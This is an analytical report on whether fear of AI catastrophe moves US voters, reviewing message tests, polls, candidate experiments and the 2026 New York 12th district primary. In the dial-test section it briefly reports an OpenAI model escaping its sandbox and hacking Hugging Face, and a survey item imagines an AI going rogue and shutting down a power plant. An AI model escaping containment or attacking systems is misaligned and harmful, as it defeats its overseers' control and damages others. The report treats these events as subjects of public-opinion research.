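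A breakdown by the Future of Life Institute comes closer to catastrophe worry. It scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the high scorers' three favourite approaches were all forms of regulation. The immediate pause was in the top three only among low scorers, who ranked it second.

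These are rankings within each group, so high scorers may still have been more likely than low scorers to support a pause. Low scorers also seem to have been more willing to approve of any approach they rated, since 39% of them supported unrestricted development as well.

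## Message tests: extinction against jobs, children and other harms

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about which danger to warn the public about. Some lead with human extinction, while others think voters respond to lost jobs and to chatbots that harm children. Some campaign money is also going to themes unrelated to catastrophe. One Democratic group is spending $4 million in four House races to attack Republicans over preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making their own AI laws (Curi 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). If these themes are what move people, a win for a candidate who promises to rein in AI may have nothing to do with fear of catastrophe.

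### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation and are unlikely to. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team takes the risk of extinction seriously, and hopes that rules such as safety tests before release and independent audits, won by campaigning on everyday harms, would also guard against catastrophe.

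Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and hold more tightly to their existing views when they get one. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a warning about rapidly improving AI sounds unrealistic. Finally, they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

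Their evidence on mobilisation comes from polls and search data. The share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% through almost three years of prominent warnings, and Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a rough measure of mobilisation, since they follow the news and are weak evidence of what people would do.

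Other surveys confirm that extinction is a low priority, but they suggest a simpler reason than fear of death. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at the 26% of people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common objection, which 36% of them raised, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

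Believing in the danger doesn't seem to make AI a priority either. In Jain's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The gap could be somewhat larger because the figures are rounded, but about nine in ten of those who expected extinction still left AI out of their top two issues.

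Nuclear weapons seem to be a counterexample to the psychological argument. Nuclear war also threatens everyone with death, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 film about it, affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the danger was familiar by then, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If familiarity made the difference, a real incident in which AI escaped control could make warnings about AI catastrophe more effective too.

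### What the Seismic test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to compare 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling, in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the strongest and the weakest. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and saw every message about three times. Each theme's messages were shown more than 10,000 times in total, enough to rank these particular messages fairly precisely.

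Messages about jobs performed best overall, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", according to the abstract, but the detailed results show it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

The survey asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It didn't record whether anyone took these actions, so the answers are predictions about behaviour. The answers also only rank the messages against each other. One theme would have come last even if every message could move a tenth of the public to write to Congress, and one would have come first even if no message moved anyone. A control group that saw no message would have distinguished these cases if the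 survey had also recorded something people did. The test therefore supports the claim that Americans find warnings about jobs more compelling than warnings about extinction, but it can't show that warnings about extinction fail to move people to act.

Even messages about jobs may not lead people to act politically. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

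The test also used only three messages per theme. One message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the result for the mental health theme. Respondents picked the other mental health messages as strongest about as often as weakest. A badly chosen message could have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of presentation.

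Messages about weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophic risk, scored better than those on inequality, mental health or existential risk. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the score. That would fit their explanation for *The Day After*, since people can picture a weapon in a way they can't picture an AI takeover.

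### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face story

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious was testing messages on AI risk that summer and rewrote its script once the details came out. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

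In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show how they feel as they listen to a script or watch an advertisement. Researchers plot a continuous line for each group to see which sentences won people over and which lost them. *Bridging the Ideological Divide*, an account by the consultancy Narrative Strategies of an advertisement about manufacturing, describes this "moment-to-moment" method as a way to find what unites and divides an audience. The dial records a reaction within seconds. A person who turns it up may have forgotten the argument a week later, and they haven't had to weigh it against anything they would lose.

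The best-received script had four steps:

1. It began with present problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. It then told the Hugging Face story as an example of an emerging problem.
3. It moved on to future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans.
4. It ended with specific government measures, on the grounds that the leading companies don't take safety seriously.

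In the first round, Engagious supported its claims about future dangers with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story and had what Engagious calls "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

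This is the best evidence that catastrophe messages work once they rest on a real event, but it is weak. Engagious did not publish the size of the groups or the dial scores. If each of the four groups had ten people, a common size for a focus group, each round had 20 conservatives. Even a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 points, and focus groups aren't random samples. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the audience more receptive before the catastrophe part.

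The Reuters/Ipsos polls show little sign of a similar shift after the incident, but both results could be right. Few people may have heard the story as Engagious told it, and most voters were already worried, so the rest may be the hardest to persuade.

For the question of whether catastrophe worry affects choices, the most important result came from the first round. Participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe:

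- tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy;
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

These people already backed the measures, so a message that made them more afraid could hardly have raised their support. Fear might still keep people from changing their minds when opponents argue back, but the tests did little to challenge their views. Engagious played participants an opposing script with optimistic claims about health, food and economic growth. They disbelieved much of it, but Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak. A real opponent would be more likely to bring up China, which worried conservatives in these groups more than liberals. Some of the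 conservative men feared that China would not limit itself if the US did, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them.

### Experiments with a control group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest published experiments on this subject, with 10,800 people in three online studies between February and June 2024. They tested whether stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as some critics believe. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits,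 while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested, and a dash means the article reports no figure.

| Belief rated | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
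|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI can cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 points is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, which is modest but plausible for five headlines. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The one sizeable fall, 0.42 points in the second study, was just short of statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made immediate harms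 seem more plausible too. Campaigners who talk about extinction therefore probably don't weaken the case on jobs or children.

As in the Seismic test, people were more concerned about present harms. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. But they rated the potential impact of the two as about equal, even though existential harm includes human extinction.

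Asking people how a message has changed them produces much larger numbers. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post about a pilot study, reports that people spent about three minutes on average with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, which the post presents as evidence that outreach works. But Graham and Coppock found this way of asking about change unreliable, and the pilot's figures can't be compared with a control group's answers.

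Two other sets of experiments measured outcomes closer to voting, though neither tested extinction against other themes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises experiments on more than 1,000 short videos, measuring how much each raised support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than those on any other topic, but the report shows the size of the effect only as dots on a chart. The sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Any increase in support for Democrats may therefore reflect the appeal of these benefits more than fear of AI.

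*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the work as a Democratic Party messaging document. The political purpose is a good reason to distrust the choice of questions. It matters less for the video tests, which measured support for a party, because that is closer to a vote than a rating of how compelling a message is.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against limits on state AI laws (preemption). They randomly assigned each respondent a candidate from one of the parties who supported preemption, faster permits for data-centre power supplies, or liability for AI companies that harm children. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Neither of the other positions helped, and in strongly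 Republican states, voters on both sides said they would be less likely to support a Republican who favoured preemption. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the positions, but the survey asked whether people would be "more or less likely" to vote for someone, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers with caution.

None of those positions concerned catastrophe, but another question in the survey did. It asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Support was 70% if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. When the harm was this specific, voters supported penalties for loss of control about as much as for harm to a teenager. That fits the Engagious result, though respondents give up nothing by approving a fine on a company.

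Beliefs and ratings may also be a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people, and recorded both their attitudes and whether they signed real petitions or gave money to charity. The chatbots affected both attitudes and behaviour, but the study found no evidence of a correlation between the two effects. This evidence is indirect, because advertisements about AI risk are a different kind of persuasion, but it suggests that a message that wins a MaxDiff ranking or a dial test might not be the one that gets people to sign a petition.

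No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how extinction messages and messages about jobs or children affect what people do. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among the 19 outcomes they measured, but their article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment with a planned 1,500 participants, who would watch one of three videos, about AI replacing workers, AI making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. Support for AI regulation is among the outcomes. The registration has no results yet, and none of the videos is about catastrophe.

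## Poll questions on whether AI would change a vote

Nearly three-quarters of US voters say they are more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI development, according to *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, a report by the radio station WSHU on a Quinnipiac University poll from late September 2026. That share is far too large to describe how people vote. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) polled ten toss-up House districts in January, 94% of the Democrats who had voted in 2024 said they had chosen Kamala Harris, and 95% of the Republicans said they had chosen Donald Trump, so only about one partisan in twenty had crossed over for any reason.

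Campaigners on both sides of the debate over AI rules have commissioned such poll questions, and each side has tended to find that its own position wins votes.

### What voters told the pollsters

Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the September question differently from the station's summary. He said people had to pick between a candidate who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go", and that 7 in 10 wanted the guardrails. If that is close to the wording, the question was better than the usual version because it didn't ask people to say whether they would change their vote. But Malloy didn't mention a party for either candidate, so a Republican could easily have pictured two Republicans.

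The sampling is probably sound. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reached 963 registered voters in July by dialling random phone numbers, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, and the majority is too large for an ordinary sampling fault to reverse. What worried these voters is less clear. In the September poll, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which Malloy put down to concerns such as the environment, noise and energy use. Someone with those concerns has a good reason to prefer the candidate who would slow AI down, whatever they think about extinction.

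The size of the majority has also hardly changed. When the AI Policy Institute was new, 76% of the voters it surveyed favoured candidates who advocate AI regulation, according to TheBlaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future*. AI has since become a subject of campaign advertising, so the figure would probably have risen if these questions measured how much AI affects people's votes. The lack of a rise weakly suggests that they measure general approval of regulation instead, but the wordings differ between polls.

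Voters react just as strongly to campaign money. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), roughly three-quarters said that money from super PACs tied to AI companies or their executives would put them off a candidate. About three in five Republicans said so, yet a Republican nominee who took the money would surely not lose 60% of her party's voters. Part of the reaction is probably dislike of big donors in general, since 85% were concerned about spending by AI companies and tech executives, but 72% were also concerned about spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group.

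The AI Policy Institute's battleground polls are about AI policy. In February, the institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, including Alaska and North Carolina. It reports that 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation. In battleground House districts, the split was 81% to 8%. None of the 28 questions in the House poll was about whether a candidate's position on AI would affect anyone's vote.

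Such wide agreement may make AI less useful for choosing between candidates. In the House districts, 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans preferred guardrails. Either candidate could safely promise them, and voters who want guardrails would then have to choose between the candidates based on another issue.

### Opposite positions that both win votes

Groups on both sides of the debate over preempting state AI laws published polls in December 2025, which allows a rare check on vote-intention questions. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that opposes preemption, had Tavern Research survey 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed a ban on state AI laws, while 15% and 14% said they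 would be more likely.

Less than two weeks later, the firm Fabrizio Ward polled 1,000 registered voters for Building America's Future, a conservative non-profit. Reyner (2025), writing for Newsmax, reports that congressional candidates gain "a decisive political advantage" by supporting a single national standard for AI "to protect children and empower parents", but gives no percentages for the advantage. Building America's Future has also spent six figures on advertisements urging Congress to pass a federal standard that overrides state laws, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

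A national standard that overrides state laws and a bill that stops states from regulating AI are close to being the same policy. In one poll a Democrat loses votes by backing it, and in the other a candidate gains them. Different voters can't explain much of this, because Harris voters in the Fabrizio Ward poll also preferred the federal approach by a double-digit margin. The descriptions explain it better, and the same reversal appears in questions that mention no candidate:

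| Poll | Federal control | State rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrizio Ward, December 2025 | 53% for one national standard set by the federal government | 33% for letting each state set its own, which could differ from national rules |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 37% for federal regulation only, with federal law overriding state laws | 49% for letting states set their own rules even if the federal government also regulates |
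| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 33% for not allowing states to regulate AI | 52% for allowing them to |

In each row, the more popular option sounds more like a promise of regulation. A "national standard" implies that someone will set one, while "states should not be allowed to regulate AI" suggests that there may be no regulation. People who simply want AI regulated could consistently give all three majority or plurality answers. Trump argued in his order on state AI laws that companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", but the candidate in the Fabrizio Ward poll supported a standard that protects children.

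Together, the two December polls suggest that voters like a candidate who sounds protective, and that a sponsor can make either side of the preemption fight sound protective. They provide very little evidence about whether preemption itself wins or loses votes.

Polls from different sponsors can disagree even when they simply ask whom people will vote for. Two rival AI groups polled the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was a candidate. The poll from Public First Action, which supports stricter safeguards, put him first with 20%. The poll from Leading the Future, whose network had spent $1.95 million on advertisements attacking him, put him at 11%, behind Jack Schlossberg at 23% and George Conway at 13%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes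 midterm race*. A poll from Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11%. Since sponsors' results can differ by nine points on a candidate's share of the vote, they can differ even more on a looser question, such as whether an issue makes someone "more or less likely" to support a candidate.

### What "more likely" counts

A simple model of one voter makes the problem easier to see. Let *p* be how much he prefers a candidate to her opponent on everything except AI, party included, with a negative number if he prefers the opponent. Let *d* be how much better he thinks she is on AI, and *w* the weight he gives to AI. He votes for her if

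*p* + *w* × *d* > 0.

Suppose three voters all think a candidate is 10 points better than her opponent on AI (*d*) and give the issue a weight of 0.5 (*w*), so AI adds 5 points to her total with each of them. The first voter's total before counting AI (*p*) is −40, so he ends at −35 and still votes for her opponent. The second starts at +40 and would have voted for her anyway. The third starts at −3, ends at +2 and switches. All three can truthfully say that her position makes them more likely to vote for her, but she gains only one vote. A vote-intention question counts everyone for whom *w* × *d* is above zero. Only voters whose *p* is between −(*w* × *d*) and zero can change the election result, and in a polarised country most voters are far from zero.

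The question also inflates the other two quantities. It mentions only AI, so people don't weigh it against other issues. It usually describes one candidate and leaves people to assume that the opponent disagrees. And because answering has no consequences, many people use their answer to say that they like the policy, as Graham and Coppock found in their experiments on questions about change.

For many voters *d* may be close to zero. The Los Angeles Times reported that in this autumn's AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either major party had an advantage on it. Disapproving of the president doesn't help someone choose a candidate for Congress unless they think the other party would do better. Individual candidates can still differ a lot, even if the parties don't.

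An invented example shows how small the gain could be. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, with 480 loyal to each party and 40 undecided. The Democrat promises guardrails, her opponent doesn't, and 73% of every group say this makes them more likely to vote for her. If only the undecided voters can move, and they vote as they answered, she wins 29 of them instead of 20. That is a gain of nine votes, or 0.9 points, and gives her a lead of 1.8 points. With 100 undecided voters, the gain would be 2.3 points. Either gain could decide a close race, so small effects are worth measuring. But a campaign can't tell from the 73% which gain it would get, or whether it would get any if the opponent promised guardrails too.

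Primaries are the most likely place for a larger effect, because the candidates share a party and *p* is usually nearer zero. Primary voters also favour regulation more. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) matched 2,840 registered voters to commercial voter files and found that 71% of those who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted AI significantly regulated, compared with 57% of the whole sample. The figure was 59% among those who had voted in the 2024 general election and 50% among those who had not. Verasight asked about regulation, not candidates, so these results don't show whether primary voters would change their vote over AI.

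### An experiment with a candidate's party and position

No published experiment appears to have shown people pairs of candidates whose party, AI position and positions on other issues all vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised features of AI rules, not of politicians. In the closest experiment, by Toscano and Stone, almost 6,200 people each heard about one candidate for Congress in their own district, whose party and position on child-harm liability, preemption or data-centre power permits were random.

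This design improves on an ordinary poll because respondents knew the candidate's party and, since each rated only one position, couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Toscano and Stone call the results "genuine causal estimates". But every respondent heard a position on AI, so there was no comparison group that heard none. The estimates also measure only what people say about their votes.

Toscano and Stone expected Trump voters in Democratic and closely divided states to back any Republican as better than the alternative, and those in safe Republican states to be freer to punish a candidate. The results partly fit. Republican voters penalised Republicans who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best, but not elsewhere, and in the states where he did worst they favoured such a candidate. This finding fits poorly with the report's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI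 positions that are winners for elected officials".

The subgroups are also small. Each of the six combinations of party and position has about 1,000 people. Splitting those by three groups of states and two political backgrounds leaves about 170 per subgroup on average, and fewer outside the Republican states, where Toscano and Stone concentrated their sample. With 170 people, the gap between "more likely" and "less likely" could easily be off by ten points. In the text, Toscano and Stone describe the effects in words, from "large political penalties" for preemption in Republican states to "extremely modest" ones for data-centre permits, and don't say how many votes either would change.

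Toscano and Stone cite three 2025 surveys by their sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, that found voters of both parties overwhelmingly against preemption. They also report that Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who support it, which is weaker opposition than the earlier surveys would suggest. They don't compare people who fear a catastrophe with people who don't.

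### Where AI ranks among other issues

Asking voters to rank issues is the easiest way to estimate how much weight they give AI, which vote-intention questions don't measure. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. People can call any number of issues urgent, but respondents to Jain's poll a month later could name just two top issues, and only 6% named AI.

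Data for Progress surveyed 447 swing voters between 15 May and 21 June, asking both which positions would move them towards a Democrat and which issue they consider most in choosing a candidate. According to The New Republic's *Swing Voters Want Progressive Populism* (2026), the three positions most likely to move them were higher taxes on the wealthy, Medicare for All, and a ban on companies using AI and personal data to set wages or prices. As the issue they consider most, 38% chose the economy, jobs and the cost of living, 17% chose programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, and 6% chose health care. Health care ranked third, so at most 6% can have chosen AI.

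These answers are compatible. Swing voters vote on the cost of living, so they like an AI rule about pay and prices. The finding suits a progressive firm, and the sample is small, with a margin of error of nearly five points. Still, the AI position that performed best among the most persuadable voters did not concern losing control of AI.

Toscano and Stone asked registered voters with children at home to pick their worries about their children's future from a list, and AI ranked in the middle. About half chose each of health and wellness (51%), safety from crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). Another 38% chose the effect of AI on their children's job prospects, the same share that chose the country's political direction, and 21% chose climate change. The only AI option was about work, so parents who feared that AI threatened their children's survival could not report it.

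In July 2026 the centre-left think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO surveyed 1,000 registered voters about technology. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) reports that voters were most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families. A Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts found that 64% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. But Amy Walter, Cook's editor-in-chief, thought the most interesting result was that voters saw the election as a repudiation of the whole political system. Voters who feel that way may well distrust AI companies and vote for an outsider without the distrust causing the vote.

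AI still seems to have been a minor issue just before the election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter article from the last days of the campaign, says that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The source is weak, but its claim fits the earlier rankings.

An issue that ranks low could still affect an election, because 6% of voters could decide a close race if most of them wanted the same thing. But many of that 6% may already be firmly committed to a party, and a ranking doesn't measure how many are.

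### Whether worried people would vote differently

None of these pollsters seems to have published vote-intention answers separately for people who fear an AI catastrophe. The Guardrails Action survey included questions on both subjects, so its data could provide that comparison. About 62% of its respondents, averaged across the three states, agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, and roughly 75% said that AI money would put them off a candidate. Those totals would fit if AI money put off every worried respondent and 34% of the others, or if it put off 60% of the worried respondents and all of the others. Worry might therefore strengthen the reaction to AI money, weaken it or have no effect.

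A candidate conjoint would give a much better answer. Suppose researchers show 3,000 people six pairs of candidates each. Every candidate is a Democrat or a Republican, supports or opposes mandatory safety tests for the most powerful AI systems, and has randomly assigned positions on the cost of living, health care and immigration. Respondents say which candidate they would vote for, or that they would not vote. The researchers ask the same people separately how much they fear a catastrophe, losing their job and a data centre nearby, and do so some weeks earlier so that the answers don't influence the choices.

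If 62% were worried about catastrophe, the researchers could estimate the difference in how much safety tests sway worried and unworried people to within about two points, or somewhat more because one person's six answers resemble each other. They could also check whether the difference remained among people with the same party and the same fear for their jobs. If it vanished, catastrophe worry would look like a by-product of party and job fears.

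Worry about AI would be least likely to change a vote when that meant voting against one's own party. With about 1,000 Republicans in the sample, a Democrat who supports the tests would face a Republican who opposes them in about 750 pairs, and the positions would be reversed in another 750. If Republicans chose the Democrat 12% of the time in the first set and 6% in the second, the candidates' positions on the tests would be shifting about six percentage points of the Republican vote. To learn whether the Republicans who switched were the ones who feared catastrophe, the researchers would want a sample several times larger.

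Even this experiment would probably overstate the effect, because respondents would read each candidate's position on AI next to four other facts, whereas many real voters know a candidate's party and little else.

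## Candidates who ran on AI safety in 2026

Four candidates for Congress in 2026 had unusually strong records or platforms on AI regulation. Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado had each helped write a state AI law, and Mallory McMorrow of Michigan had published a detailed AI agenda. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in the House, Bores lost his Democratic primary, and McMorrow withdrew a month before her primary. Actual votes are the hardest of the four tests, but AI was only one of many reasons to choose or reject these candidates.

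### The primary in New York's 12th district

The district covers Midtown Manhattan and the neighbourhoods on either side of Central Park. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the Democratic primary on 23 June effectively decided who would replace Jerry Nadler, who is retiring.

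Bores, a state assemblyman and former data scientist at the technology firm Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, an assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump.

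| Candidate | Emerson poll, 16–17 May | AARP poll, 27 May–1 June (aged 50 and over) | Result, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Nina Schwalbe | not given | 2% | 7% |
| George Conway | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| Undecided | 32% | 21% | – |

The results come from City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), and the polls from Emerson College Polling and AARP (2026), the organisation for older Americans. Lasher led Bores by two points in Emerson's poll, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, and he won by four. The last five weeks of advertising didn't visibly change the gap between them.

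Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Even a voter who cared only about AI might have struggled to choose between him and another candidate who supported the law. Together, the two took 74% of the vote. Most coverage still treated the race as a test of whether voters care about AI. NOTUS reported that Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long history in Democratic politics.

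The AI companies' own money blurred the choice further. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation, spent about $8 million against Bores. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg News tally that NDTV Profit published. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. (Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money isn't used on elections.)

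Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts Public First's share lower, at just over $13 million, but counts more than $19 million spent supporting Bores. That includes $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. So Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but about as much as Leading the Future and Bloomberg combined.

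Both leading rivals attacked Bores over the money supporting him. In the June debate, Lasher accused Bores of telling "half the story" by not mentioning Anthropic, and Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies (Izaguirre 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). A voter who feared what AI companies might build could have voted against Bores because an AI company's leaders wanted him to win.

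Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. Transformer reports that Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher, who won, also rose from 61% to 68%, so Bores's gain came from the other candidates. Attacks that make a little-known candidate better known would produce this pattern whether or not voters cared about AI.

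### What voters heard, and what they said mattered

The first advertisement from Think Big, the arm of Leading the Future that works in Democratic races, focused heavily on Bores's wish to regulate AI at state level, according to CNN (2025). By January the group had switched to his work at Palantir, and its next advertisement accused him of making money there by "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement and $326,000 on the second. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

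His supporters seldom talked about AI itself either. During one commercial break in the June debate, three of the five advertisements were about Bores. Think Big's ad claimed that he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him. One featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors to destroy Bores, and the other presented him as a champion of the working class. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, spent $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted him to lose, as Wimbish reported in The American Prospect.

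None of these advertisements dealt with human extinction or loss of control. That is some indirect evidence about voters, because groups with millions of dollars and a strong interest in AI policy concluded that Democrats in Manhattan would respond more to messages about Trump, deportations and billionaires. This fits the Seismic message test, in which warnings about existential risk came last.

The AARP poll suggests that the advertisers had judged the district correctly. For the poll, Siena Research Institute asked 416 registered Democrats aged 50 and over which issue was personally most important in deciding their vote. Threats to democracy got 49%, the cost of living 9%, and jobs and the economy 8%. AI wasn't among the eleven issues offered, so the poll has no figure for AI to compare with these. But only 3% didn't pick an issue from the list, so it is hard to argue that AI was the deciding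 issue for a large share of older voters.

In Emerson's poll, men preferred Bores to Lasher by 27% to 19%, while women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. But women were much more concerned about AI than men in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. If concern about AI had been the main reason people supported Bores, he should have done better among women than among men. This evidence is weak, because each group had only about 200 people and Bores, a former Palantir data scientist, may have appealed to men for reasons unrelated to regulation.

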